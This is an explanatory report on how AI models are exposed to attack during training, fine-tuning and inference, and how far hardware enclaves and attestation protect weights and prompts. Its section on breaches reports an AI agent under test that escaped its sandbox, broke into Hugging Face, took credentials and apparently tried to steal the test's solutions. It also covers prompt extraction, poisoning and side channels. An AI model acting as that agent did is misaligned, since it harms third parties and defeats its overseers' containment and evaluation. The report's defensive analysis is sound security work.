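# Security exposure of AI models in training, fine-tuning and inference, and the protection hardware enclaves give

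## What are the stages of a model's life, and what is a hardware enclave?

A hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is an isolated region of a computer whose memory the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. In AI, an enclave can hide both a model and users' data from the company whose machines run the model. How much this helps depends on what the machine holds and who is attacking, and both change over a model's life. Developers first train a model on a very large body of data (pre-training). They or their customers then train it further on a smaller, chosen set (fine-tuning). After that, the model answers requests (inference).

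### The three stages

Today's AI models are networks of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a weight, or parameter, which is a number that sets the connection's strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Anyone who copies the finished weights and knows the architecture, meaning the order and layout of the calculations, can run the model. The weights are worth stealing because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

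Pre-training comes first and, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), often needs more computing and data than any other stage. In each round of training, the machines run a batch of data through the model and compute a loss, which measures how far off the predictions were. They then work backwards through the network to find the gradients, which show how the loss would change with each weight. An optimiser updates the weights using these gradients and the optimiser state, which consists of running averages of earlier gradients kept in memory. The machines therefore hold raw training data, weights, gradients and optimiser state at the same time. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, also lists activations (the intermediate results of the calculation) and working space for communication between processors.

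The weights are a small part of the data held during training. *MegaTrain* (2026), a paper on training very large models with a single GPU (the processor that does most AI calculation), puts weights, gradients and running averages at a minimum of 12 bytes per parameter, of which the weights take 2. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the total is 840 GB. Developers also save checkpoints, copies of the weights from which they can resume after a crash. *TierCheck* (2026) counts 14 bytes per parameter for a full snapshot, with 2 for the weights in 16-bit form and 12 for a more precise copy of them plus the running averages. The two totals differ because the snapshot leaves out the gradients and *MegaTrain*'s minimum leaves out the precise copy. *LLMTailor* (2026) also finds that a checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model, and explains that training resumed without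 the optimiser state can show large spikes or noisy updates. A thief who only wants to run the model needs just the 16-bit weights, which for 70 billion parameters make up 140 GB of the 980 GB snapshot.

Few people can reach these machines beyond the developer's engineers and the cluster's operator, which may be a cloud company. The training data is more open, since much of it comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that this stage took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, including crash restarts, for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. The team published the intermediate checkpoints along with the final model, but a developer with a secret model would have to guard all of these files for its own model. The Olmo timetable is only a rough guide for the largest models, which have hundreds of billions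 to a few trillion parameters according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic.

Fine-tuning runs the same loop on less data. For Olmo it took about nine days and had three parts: imitating example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. The team ran each part several times with different settings, so even a short stage can leave behind many versions of the model. When fine-tuning changes all the weights, the machines hold everything they held in pre-training. A cheaper method freezes the base model and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, so only the adapter needs gradients and optimiser state.

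Fine-tuning involves more people, because many providers let customers upload their own examples through a fine-tuning interface. These examples may be confidential company records. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of hosted language models, ranks adapters with the model's weights as the provider's most valuable assets.

At inference, the machine no longer holds gradients or optimiser state. It holds the weights, any adapters, the users' prompts and the model's outputs. A prompt often includes more than the user typed, such as the application developer's hidden instructions, retrieved documents and results from other software. The machine also caches intermediate results for the tokens so far (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes), so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. This cache is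 as sensitive as the prompt, because an attacker who can read it may be able to reconstruct the original input. Zhou and colleagues review a defence against this attack. Serving software also processes several customers' requests together on the same GPUs, and may let those requests share parts of the cache to save money.

Inference lasts as long as the provider offers the model, and it is the stage at which by far the most people interact with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI.

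### Parties and attackers

Four parties have something at stake. The model owner trained or adapted the model and wants to keep the weights secret. The data owner supplies data, and the user sends prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these two as one party, which is reasonable for inference, but in fine-tuning they can be different parties. For example, a hospital may own the records used to train an adapter that thousands of other people later query. The operator controls the machine and its hypervisor.

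One company can have several of these roles. A firm that sells access to its own model on its own servers is both model owner and operator, and only its customers have reason to distrust the operator. If the same firm installs its model in a bank's data centre, the bank becomes the operator and the firm has reason to distrust the bank. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a vendor's account, points out that the operator also can't be sure the model owner's software is harmless to the host.

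The attackers fall into six groups. The last column gives the nearest of the six classes that Zhou and colleagues use.

| Attacker | Position | Typical aim | Nearest class in Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Has no legitimate access and breaks in, or watches network traffic | Copy weights or data | Side-channel observer (traffic), supply-chain attacker (planted files) |
| Other tenant | Rents capacity on the same hardware | Infer another customer's prompts from timing | Side-channel observer |
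| Operator | Controls the machine and its hypervisor | Read data, copy weights | Provider or intermediary |
| Insider at the developer | Has working access to code, storage or keys | Copy weights, tamper with training | None |
| Malicious user | Sends prompts or uploads fine-tuning data | Copy the model's abilities, obtain forbidden answers, strip out safety training | Query-only user, customisation user |
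| Poisoner of public data | Publishes material that developers or applications later collect | Plant hidden behaviour, hijack a task | Supply-chain attacker, content injector |

The empty cell matters because an engineer who steals from their employer can reach the weights at every stage. A review organised around a service and its customers has little reason to single out this threat, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic do consider it. They suggest that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may want to isolate the weights from the start of pre-training, so that even the owner's staff have no direct access.

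The groups also overlap. An outsider who takes over the hypervisor gains an operator's powers, so a defence against one has to work against the other. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, distinguishes two more attackers: someone with physical access to the server, and the chip's manufacturer or a firm in its supply chain.

### Why ordinary encryption stops short

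The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers, describes data as at rest (in storage), in transit (on a network) or in use (during computation) in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). Encryption protects data in storage and on networks well, because a stolen disk or an intercepted message is useless without the key.

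Data is harder to protect during computation, because the processor needs decrypted weights and inputs to multiply them, and these readable values sit in memory. On an ordinary cloud server, the provider can read the memory of any virtual machine it runs, as ANSSI notes, even if the customer has encrypted the disk and the connection.

Some cryptographic methods compute on data without exposing it. Homomorphic encryption works directly on encrypted values, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed. Secure multi-party computation splits the work among machines so that none sees the complete inputs. Zhou and colleagues report that the first such system to run a 7-billion-parameter model needed about five minutes per token. At that rate, a hundred-token answer takes more than eight hours. Enclaves are attractive because the processor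 computes on readable values at near its normal speed, while the hardware restricts who else can see those values.

### What an enclave promises

The Confidential Computing Consortium defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by "performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". Under this definition, an enclave is meant to give its user three assurances.

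Confidentiality means that unauthorised parties, including the operating system, the hypervisor, system administrators and the infrastructure owner, cannot see data while the enclave is using it. In the usual mechanism, as ANSSI describes it, the processor decrypts data as it fetches it from memory, using a key specific to that workload. It computes on the decrypted data inside the isolated environment, then encrypts the results before returning them to memory. The key stays in the hardware, and software cannot access it. Recent GPUs can extend this protection to the accelerator.

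Integrity means that unauthorised parties cannot change the data or the code inside the enclave. An operator who could change the code could make it write out the secrets, without having to break the encryption.

Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software the enclave loaded and on what kind of chip. In the consortium's outline, the checker sends the remote machine a fresh random challenge. A trusted hardware component gathers measurements of the software, typically hashes (short fingerprints that change if the code changes), and signs them together with the challenge. The checker verifies the signature, compares the measurements with the expected values, and confirms that the reply contains the challenge, so an old report can't be reused. A key server can require this check before it releases the key to a model's weights.

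The consortium lists attestation among the features that a TEE "may" have, but its definition of confidential computing requires it. Without attestation, a remote customer has only the operator's word that there is an enclave. Zhou and colleagues found that, even with suitable hardware, customers can't switch on an enclave or check its attestation unless the provider lets them.

Enclaves come in two main forms. A process-based enclave, such as Intel's SGX, protects part of one program. A confidential virtual machine, such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, protects a whole virtual machine, and existing applications can run in it unchanged. However, a confidential virtual machine has a larger trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. This base includes an entire guest operating system, and a flaw anywhere in that system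 can expose the secrets inside the virtual machine.

The consortium's stated aim is to reduce the access of a platform's "owner/operator/pwner" (a pwner is someone who has hacked their way into control) until this route is "not an economically or logically viable attack". It concedes that there is no absolute security, and that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently from ordinary criminals. It counts simple physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between processor and memory, as within scope, but ANSSI reports that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks. A buyer would do well to go by the vendor's exclusions.

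Researchers have regularly bypassed enclave protections over the past decade, and ANSSI considers them insufficient against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It still recommends enabling confidential virtual machines where they are available, as an extra layer of defence.

Enclaves do not guarantee availability. An operator can refuse to start an enclave or shut it down at any moment, and the consortium, ANSSI and NVIDIA all exclude this from the protection. In pre-training, an operator who repeatedly shuts down the enclave can ruin the schedule of a weeks-long run without learning any of the model's weights.

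### Three questions to ask of any attack

Remote attestation identifies the software running in an enclave but does not check the data it processes, so software that passes attestation will process a poisoned document as readily as a sound one. Some descriptions of enclaves overstate the protection they give. In a 2024 post on the consortium's own blog, Kimmich wrongly claims that remote attestation ensures that a model's predictions rest on trusted data inputs.

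A short test keeps such claims in check:

1. Does the attacker stand outside the enclave? Someone whose data or instructions the approved software accepts is already inside for this purpose, wherever that person happens to sit.
2. Does the attack need to read or alter protected memory? If it doesn't, isolating the memory blocks nothing.
3. Would attestation show what went wrong? It would if someone had swapped the software or run it outside an enclave. Approved software that does its normal work on harmful input produces the same report as always.

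A cloud administrator who wants to copy a model's weights from an ordinary server can dump the virtual machine's memory. If the model runs in an enclave, that memory is encrypted, so the dump gives her only ciphertext. Attestation wouldn't detect the dump, because reading memory doesn't change the software, but it helps if she instead starts a copy of the serving program altered to save the weights to disk. The altered program's measurements don't match the expected ones, so the key server withholds the key, unless she controls that server too. Enclaves are designed to stop an administrator from copying the weights, and they do so as long as the hardware is secure.

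An enclave doesn't stop a user from typing a prompt designed to make the model reveal its hidden instructions. It decrypts the prompt and passes it to the model like any other. The user can do this remotely and doesn't need to read protected memory, because the model sends him the answer. Attestation would show the right software on the right chip throughout the attack. The weakness is in the model, which receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one sequence of tokens. Zhou and colleagues observe that nothing in current models enforces a boundary between the two. Designers of enclave systems often say that they leave such users to other defences. *SpliTEE* (2026), a design that uses an enclave to hide prompts from the service provider, excludes attacks in which a user works out the model's parameters from enough prompts and responses.

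## Where have AI systems been breached so far?

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Both companies have published accounts of the attack, so it is one of the best-documented breaches in AI. An enclave would have done little to keep the agent out. Other incidents since 2023 involve exposed access tokens, malicious downloads and leaked weights. Of these, an enclave could have helped most with the leaked weights.

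### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face was taking a cybersecurity test that asked it to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was evaluating several models with reduced safeguards, and an unreleased research model was responsible for most of what followed. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. The agent escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a proxy that let it download software packages. It then gained administrator access to a public code-testing service hosted by another company's customer, and attacked Hugging Face from there. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary of the events.

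Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that people upload, and the agent got in by uploading malicious ones. One dataset pointed to files on the processing machine's disk, and the software that read the dataset returned those files, including passwords and access tokens. Another hid code in a configuration template, and the software ran the code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent then took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials for the company's cloud systems and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions, dated from 9 to 13 July.

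The agent took surprisingly little given how much access it had. Hugging Face first reported that the agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. In the later summary, the company says the only customer content involved was five datasets, which seem to relate to the test the agent was taking. The agent also read records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions. The company found no tampering with public models. Many developers start from a downloaded model or dataset, so a change to a popular one could have spread into other companies' pre-training and fine-tuning.

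If Hugging Face had run its dataset software in an enclave, the software would still have opened the malicious datasets, because it was built to process datasets. Encrypted memory wouldn't have hidden the tokens, since the agent got them through a program that was allowed to read them. Attestation at startup would have confirmed that the approved software was loaded.

Once the agent controlled the underlying machine, it had roughly the powers of an operator. An enclave might have limited what it could do next. If the other programs on that machine had run in separate confidential virtual machines, the agent couldn't have read their memory. But it would still have had the stolen credentials, which could give it access to other systems.

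OpenAI needed to stop the agent from reaching the outside world, which is what a sandbox is meant to do. An enclave protects a program from outside access, so running the agent in one would have left the flaw in the proxy. It could also have made the agent harder to watch, because monitoring tools on the host machine can't read protected memory.

### Exposed tokens and malicious downloads

Hugging Face had an earlier breach in Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that the company suspected someone had accessed some of the applications' secrets. Hugging Face revoked some access tokens and notified the people affected.

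This breach belongs mostly to the inference stage, since Spaces runs finished applications. With an enclave and key release, only an attested application would have received the key to decrypt the secrets. That could have stopped an intruder who copied the secrets from the platform's storage or memory. It would have failed if the intruder used an account that was allowed to read them, unless the company had closed that account's access too.

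Attackers can also target the people who download from a platform rather than the platform itself. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) describes a project that posed as OpenAI's and installed malware that steals credentials. CipherWatch reports that 244,000 users received it, but this is a secondary source and the figure may be rough. The project contained a small loader program that fetched the malware only when run, so a scan of the project's files didn't find the malware. Hugging Face removed the project after the security company HiddenLayer reported it.

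The victims ran this program themselves, so an enclave would have run it too. Attestation might not have caught it, because a measurement taken at startup covers the loader but not the code it downloads later. A company that allowed only approved programs in its enclaves would have been safer, but the protection would have come from the approval, which a company can also require on ordinary machines.

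AI developers also depend on the same free software packages as everyone else. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites two attacks on such software from March 2024. One hit PyPI, the main public store for packages in the programming language Python, and led its operators to suspend new projects and new accounts. In the other, a developer discovered malicious code hidden in xz, a widely used compression tool. The code could have let attackers into servers. Neither attack was aimed specifically at AI, but a compromised package can end up on machines used for training, fine-tuning or inference.

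An enclave doesn't protect a developer who builds a compromised package into the approved software. The hardware measures the bad version and signs a report that matches what the developer expected. Once someone discovers the problem, the developer can use the attestation measurements to work out which machines loaded the bad version, and can stop the key server from releasing keys to that version.

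### Leaked weights

RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of their time were permanently leaked. It cites news reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

If a model owner gives someone the decrypted weights, the recipient can share them with anyone, even if the owner's own servers use enclaves. The owner could instead send encrypted weights and release the key only to an enclave that runs the model and returns its answers. The recipient could then use the model without having decrypted weights to leak. This only works if the approved software cannot export the weights and the enclave can resist attacks by a recipient with physical access to the machine.

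Someone who steals a model avoids the cost of training it, which RAND's sources put at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also remove any limits on what the model will do, and the owner can't monitor how people use the stolen copy.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

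The public cases cover only a few of the ways to steal a model. For a fuller list, RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and searched for real attacks on any kind of computer system. It included a route if it found evidence that attackers had used it, or if enough of the experts vouched for it. The result is 38 routes in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code (4 routes)
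- stealing or misusing credentials (4)
- breaking the access control system (4)
- going around the main defences, for example by finding a less secure copy of the weights (3)
- attacks specific to AI, including model extraction (5)
- eavesdropping, side channels and access to isolated networks (3)
- physical access, from planted devices to a military takeover (7)
- suppliers of software, equipment and services (3)
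- recruiting or pressuring people (5)

RAND also estimated how likely different attackers would be to succeed with each route against an average technology company with only basic security. It gave bribery a 60–80% chance of success for a criminal group or a typical state operation, and more than 80% for a top-priority operation by a leading state. These figures are rough averages of expert opinion, and they aren't the chances of stealing a model, because an attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights.

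An enclave can help protect model weights from a bribed engineer if its software never outputs them and the engineer can't approve a new version alone. RAND recommends a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to this software take effect, so that other people have time to notice a malicious one.

RAND then set out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each class of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels before it.

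| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access logs, multifactor login, basic encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Fewer people with access, interfaces that make copying hard |
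| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Enclaves, hardware limits on how much data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation, or sealed devices that never output the weights |

RAND first includes enclaves at SL4 and sets three conditions for them. They must withstand physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the enclave and never leave it. The enclave must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. The GPU enclaves of 2024 did not meet the first condition, and RAND considered the technology not yet ready for production, but the experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step for protecting weights.

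SL4 also limits the total data that can leave the protected machines. RAND gives the example of capping a year's output at 5% of the size of the weights. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 140 GB of weights, the cap would be 7 GB. At about four bytes per token, the whole installation could produce only about 55 tokens per second, which would serve very few users at once. The limit is looser for larger models, and an owner can run several installations. Experts disagreed about the measure, with some expecting it to barely affect legitimate use and others expecting severe harm.

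RAND offers two options for SL5. The first is a completely isolated network that lets out no more than 50 GB a month. The same 140 GB model could still leave within three months, but RAND had models with terabytes of weights in mind and also wants several people to approve every transfer. The second is a sealed, tamper-proof device that holds the weights and can only fine-tune the model or run it. Its hardware, and not just approved software, would prevent it from outputting the weights. The hardware would also restrict the fine-tuning settings so that a customer couldn't work out the weights from many fine-tuning requests.

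RAND expects developers to use the isolated network for training and the sealed devices for models in service. Enclaves therefore have a larger role in inference and customer fine-tuning than in pre-training. RAND knew of no such sealed device in 2024 and considered SL5 impossible at the time. The experts disagreed about the top levels. Some believed SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

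In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended this work to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It lists 44 attack routes and another five security levels, which don't replace those for weights. Enclaves are less useful for protecting this knowledge because much of it is in documents, messages and people's heads. An engineer can reveal an important technique in a short conversation. RAND still considers the problem manageable and suggests that leading developers may already follow many of the measures at the lower levels.

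*Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* is a short RAND guide for people choosing enclave products. It repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. This conflicts with RAND's 2024 finding about GPUs and with ANSSI's observation that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks. The guide also uses "attestation" for assurances about a model's fairness and performance, which a hardware signature can't provide.

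### Reach, gain and persistence

A stage's exposure depends on how many attackers can reach it, how much they gain, and how long the damage goes unnoticed.

More people can reach inference systems than fine-tuning services, and the fewest can reach the machines used for pre-training. Outsiders can reach the pre-training data far more easily than those machines. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unrealistic. RAND also warns that researchers may copy weights to other servers, and each copy gives a thief another target.

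An attacker's gain depends more on the kind of access than on whether the model is in training, fine-tuning or inference. Someone who controls the machines can copy usable weights at any stage, along with the training data or the users' prompts. During training, they can also change what the model learns. An ordinary user gains much less from a single request, although many requests together can reveal some of a model's abilities.

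How long a breach's effects last depends most on what the attacker takes or changes. Hugging Face could revoke its stolen credentials and rebuild the affected machines within days. Nobody can take back leaked weights or a confidential prompt that an intruder has read. The effects of data poisoning during pre-training may last longest without anyone noticing, because every later version built on the model inherits them. An attack through a prompt usually affects only one conversation, unless the model can take actions or save information for later.

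### Why the public record is misleading

Known incidents are a poor guide to how often each stage is attacked. Users and researchers can test a public model at any time and publish what they find, but they can't inspect a private training cluster, so they depend on the developer to notice and disclose attacks on it.

Developers can miss even attacks that leave many traces, and a careful insider who copies one checkpoint would leave far fewer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI overlooked several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Hugging Face's detection system did find the intrusion, but the agent was taking thousands of actions, which probably made it easier to detect. Hugging Face also retrieved some of the agent's logs from the outside service the agent had used, which helped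 to reconstruct the attack.

Skilled attackers also stay hidden for longer. RAND notes that advanced, long-running intrusions mostly go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. A count of known incidents will therefore underestimate theft, probably by the largest margin for the most capable attackers.

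The people who publish the evidence often have a stake in it. OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated their own failures, and HiddenLayer, which reported the fake project, sells security for AI systems. Their accounts aren't necessarily wrong, but these interests affect which incidents become public and how much detail the accounts include. In its carefully worded first statement, Hugging Face said it had verified that its software packages were clean, but for public models it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering.

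Academic research also leans towards inference. Of the 120 studies Zhou and colleagues reviewed, 44.2% were about the model's behaviour, such as whether users could make it break its rules. They included only some of the studies on this subject, so the true share may be higher. Their review counts studies rather than breaches, so it can't show which stage attackers prefer.

Ranking the stages by how often they are breached would require records of the stage at which each incident occurred and the number of systems at risk at that stage. RAND's estimates can't replace these records. RAND considered training, research and several kinds of deployment, but it scored each attack route by type of attacker, not by stage. It also left out data poisoning and most prompt attacks because it was studying the theft of weights.

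The evidence supports ranking the stages by reach, with inference first, fine-tuning second and the machines used for pre-training last. Ranking pre-training first for persistence is reasonable, but that ranking is based on how models are built rather than on a record of real attacks. The stages are too close to rank by what an attacker gains without specifying who the attacker is.

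## How does an enclave protect a model that runs on GPUs?

A confidential virtual machine protects what runs on a server's main processor (CPU). But a large model does most of its calculation on GPUs, and the operator can normally read their memory too. The weights must therefore travel from storage, through the CPU and on to one or more GPUs without becoming readable to the operator. Suppose a developer wants to run a 140 GB model on a GPU server rented from a cloud company, without letting the company copy the model. The reference design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in June 2025 covers this case. The weights stay encrypted at first, and a key service sends an enclave the key only after the enclave has shown which software it loaded.

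### Starting the virtual machine

The developer encrypts the weights with a data key. A key service then encrypts, or wraps, the data key with a master key that never leaves the service, so the developer can store the wrapped key beside the encrypted weights. Anyone with access to the cloud storage can copy both files but can't use them. A thief might still keep them, hoping that the master key leaks or someone breaks the encryption years later. The unencrypted originals on the developer's own servers are an easier target. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying these originals once the encrypted copy is ready.

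The operator then starts a confidential virtual machine from an image that contains the serving software. The hardware hashes the starting software as it loads and encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key the operator can't obtain. The image holds a general program that can fetch, decrypt and run a model. The operator can read the image, so the developer must not put any secrets in it. The operator can also copy the encrypted weights at this stage, but the machine doesn't yet hold the key to decrypt them.

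The hash may cover less than a customer expects. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) distinguishes four levels of attestation, from the chip at the bottom to the applications at the top. In their most basic form, today's confidential virtual machines attest mainly the two lowest levels, and only as they were at launch, so the developer can't use the report to check the program that will handle the weights. For the report to cover that program, each piece of software has to measure the next one before starting it and store the result where later software can't rewrite it.

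### Starting the GPU in confidential mode

NVIDIA introduced its confidential GPU mode with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. NVIDIA has published few details of how it works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the design. They added logging to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's drivers, observed the closed parts from outside, and compared what they saw with the company's patents.

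When the GPU starts, several small processors in it load their firmware (built-in software) in a fixed order, and each piece needs a valid NVIDIA signature to run. An operator can write altered firmware to the card, but the GPU should block it from running. The GPU then sets aside most of its memory as a protected region and closes the routes the host machine normally uses to read that memory and the GPU's control registers.

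Gu and colleagues tested the closed routes by reading all 4.2 million positions in an H100's register space, as a hostile operator might. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the positions returned a value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 positions still gave other values. Some of these are probably needed to manage the GPU. The researchers couldn't tell what most of them do and called on NVIDIA to explain.

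Access controls keep the host out of the protected region, but on the H100 the data in the GPU's memory chips is not encrypted. It is unclear whether Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a performance study, reports that it does, but no Blackwell GPU in confidential mode was available for the study to test. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes the memory as access-controlled but not encrypted. It relies on Gu and colleagues' analysis of the H100 and on its own finding that a Blackwell GPU calculates at almost full speed in confidential mode. That speed isn't strong evidence, since a fast encryption circuit might also barely slow the GPU. Encryption would matter mostly against an attacker who opens the chip package to reach the memory, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks.

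Next, the driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret using SPDM, a standard protocol. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it. Twelve protect traffic with the GPU's control and security processors, and 32 protect bulk copies, with separate keys for each direction. Each channel also keeps a counter that changes with every message, so the operator can't record an encrypted message and send it again later. The operator can watch all of this traffic but should be able to learn only details such as its size and timing.

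### Releasing the key

The developer now needs evidence about both chips. The CPU signs a report on the virtual machine. The GPU signs its own report with a key it derives from its firmware measurements and a secret NVIDIA fused into the chip at the factory. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the GPU's report also includes a fresh random challenge from the checker.

Gu and colleagues traced the GPU check, which a program inside the virtual machine performs. The program receives a chain of certificates linking the GPU's signing key to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a tampered driver could supply a false one, and queries an online NVIDIA service to find out whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain. The GPU's report has 64 slots for measurements of firmware and settings, which the program compares with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

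A developer could still check the CPU and forget to check the GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for running clusters of confidential machines, avoids this by including the GPU's evidence in one combined report, with the CPU as the starting point for trust. NVIDIA describes a service that checks the evidence from both chips before the virtual machine receives any model keys.

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the key then reaches the enclave in four steps:

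1. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the enclave's memory, can decrypt it.
2. The enclave sends the key service an attestation report that includes the public key, along with the wrapped data key.
3. The key service checks the hardware's signature and compares the measurements with the policy for this model.
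4. If they match, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it back.

The operator relays these messages across the network and can read the report, but can't decrypt the reply. It also can't substitute another public key, because the hardware's signature covers the one in the report. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, builds this into its key service, which encrypts its answer with the public key from the attestation document when a request includes one. Only the enclave and the key service handle the unencrypted data key, so whoever controls the key service could also get it.

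Users who send confidential prompts need a similar link. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a report describes an environment, but the user must also know that the encrypted connection ends there. Otherwise an operator could show the user a genuine report from an enclave while receiving the prompts on an ordinary server. The user can detect this if the report includes the connection's public key.

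### Moving the weights to the GPUs

The enclave uses the data key to decrypt the weights in the virtual machine's protected memory. Any software with full rights inside the virtual machine, including its operating system, can then read them, but the host can't.

The GPU cannot directly access that protected memory, so the driver encrypts the weights again with one of the session keys and places them in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both chips can reach. The GPU fetches them over PCIe, the link between CPU and GPU, and decrypts them in its protected region. The operator can read the staging buffer and tap the link, but gets only ciphertext. These extra steps cause part of the slowdown from using enclaves. Gu and colleagues note that both Hopper and Blackwell still required them under a recent NVIDIA driver. Chip makers are developing a way for the GPU to access the virtual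 machine's memory directly, and Linux gained initial support for the necessary link encryption in February 2026.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which the key goes straight to the accelerator. The CPU then only passes along encrypted data and doesn't need an enclave. This would remove a guest operating system from the trusted computing base. NVIDIA's current mode doesn't support this design because it depends on the confidential virtual machine to configure the GPU.

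A model that is too large for one GPU needs several, which exchange intermediate results over a fast link called NVLink. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs don't encrypt this link because encryption would slow it down. As a workaround, NVIDIA assigns a whole group of connected GPUs to one customer. This keeps other customers off the link, but someone who taps it could still read the traffic.

Blackwell does encrypt NVLink, for up to eight GPUs according to NVIDIA. Yin and Wang, who work for the confidential computing company Phala, tested this on a server with eight Blackwell GPUs. They measured 510 GB per second between two GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. When they ran two customers side by side, each could see only its own GPUs. But the operator's software decides which GPUs form a group and programs the switches between them. Customers can't check that software or the switches' routing tables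 through attestation, so they have to trust the operator to set up the switches correctly. Encryption should limit what misrouted traffic reveals.

Once the model is running, the operator also loses some ordinary diagnostic tools. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that confidential mode disables detailed profiling and restricts precise timers, because these could reveal what the GPU is doing.

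### What the operator can still see

Gu and colleagues looked for security gaps in the traffic between the virtual machine and a single H100. They identified six paths that data can take.

| Path | How they traced it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Intercepted the calls and dumped the shared memory | Contents encrypted, but headers, queue positions and memory addresses readable |
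| Memory transfers through that processor | Timed 4,394 transfers | Transfers of 4,096 bytes take visibly longer than small ones |
| Reports of memory errors | Caused errors on purpose | A readable pointer that moves with each new error |
| Shared CPU and GPU address space | Logged the drivers' steps and put them in order | Setup commands readable but signed, queue positions and completion signals unprotected |
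| Wiping GPU memory | Followed the signing calls back to their source | Commands readable but signed, completion signals unprotected |
| Data and code of GPU programs (CUDA) | Watched key requests and encryption calls | Unknown, because the software is closed-source |

The command path exposed the most. To communicate with the control processor, the driver keeps a table of memory addresses in unprotected memory. The table's first entry is its own address, so an operator can find the table by scanning memory for a page that begins with that page's address. The table then leads to every command in the queue. The commands' contents are encrypted, but Gu and colleagues found that the readable headers can be enough to guess some types of command with high accuracy. The operator can also change the queue positions, which might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands.

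These leaks expose metadata and don't give an operator the weights or prompts, but they could help someone work out what a customer's program is doing. They also weaken the integrity guarantee, because an operator who can reorder commands has some influence over the computation without knowing what the commands contain.

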